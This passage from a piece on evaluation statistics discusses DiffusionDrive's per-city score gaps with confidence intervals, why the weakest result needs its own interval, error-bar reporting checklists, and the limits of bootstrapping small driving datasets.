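Poh and colleagues' city-by-city results show how misleading an overall test can be. The table gives DiffusionDrive's gap at places that an original training drive had passed.

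| City | Gap in PDM score | 95% interval from drives |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.5 | 5.0 to 8.5 |
| Boston | 3.7 | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| Pittsburgh | 16.1 | 11.2 to 21.6 |
| Las Vegas | 3.8 | 2.5 to 5.1 |

The gap's interval is above zero in each of the four cities. A t-interval that treats the cities as a sample includes zero, running from −1.8 to 16.9, because the exceptionally large gap in Pittsburgh widens it. The table shows each city's interval, Pittsburgh's large gap, and the smallest gap.

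With only a few datasets, reporting each gain with its own interval and pointing out the worst is more useful than giving one overall p-value. The worst result needs an interval because chance exaggerates the lowest of several results just as it does the highest. A formal test becomes more worthwhile with more datasets, such as the 24 that Westny and colleagues used for traffic forecasting.

Recent guidance on model evaluation mostly concerns how to calculate and describe these intervals. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) contains a checklist where authors state which source of variation the error bars cover, such as the train/test split or the initialization, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. For a mean over four datasets, the standard deviation is twice the standard error.

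*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-examined published comparisons of how similar different vision models' mistakes are, and found that many reported differences weren't statistically reliable. It recommends reporting intervals for individual results and checking whether rankings are stable. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers intervals for paired and grouped results, and its documentation says that "every routine it implements is decades old". Driving researchers could use the same methods if teams published one row per test scene, with both models' scores and the drive the scene came from.

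Some steering datasets may be too small to resample by drive. Shen and colleagues used eight minutes of A2D2 driving, and if it all comes from a single drive, there are no other drives to resample. Cutting the recording into one-minute blocks would give about eight blocks, which is too few for a dependable bootstrap, and adding more corrupted copies wouldn't increase that number.
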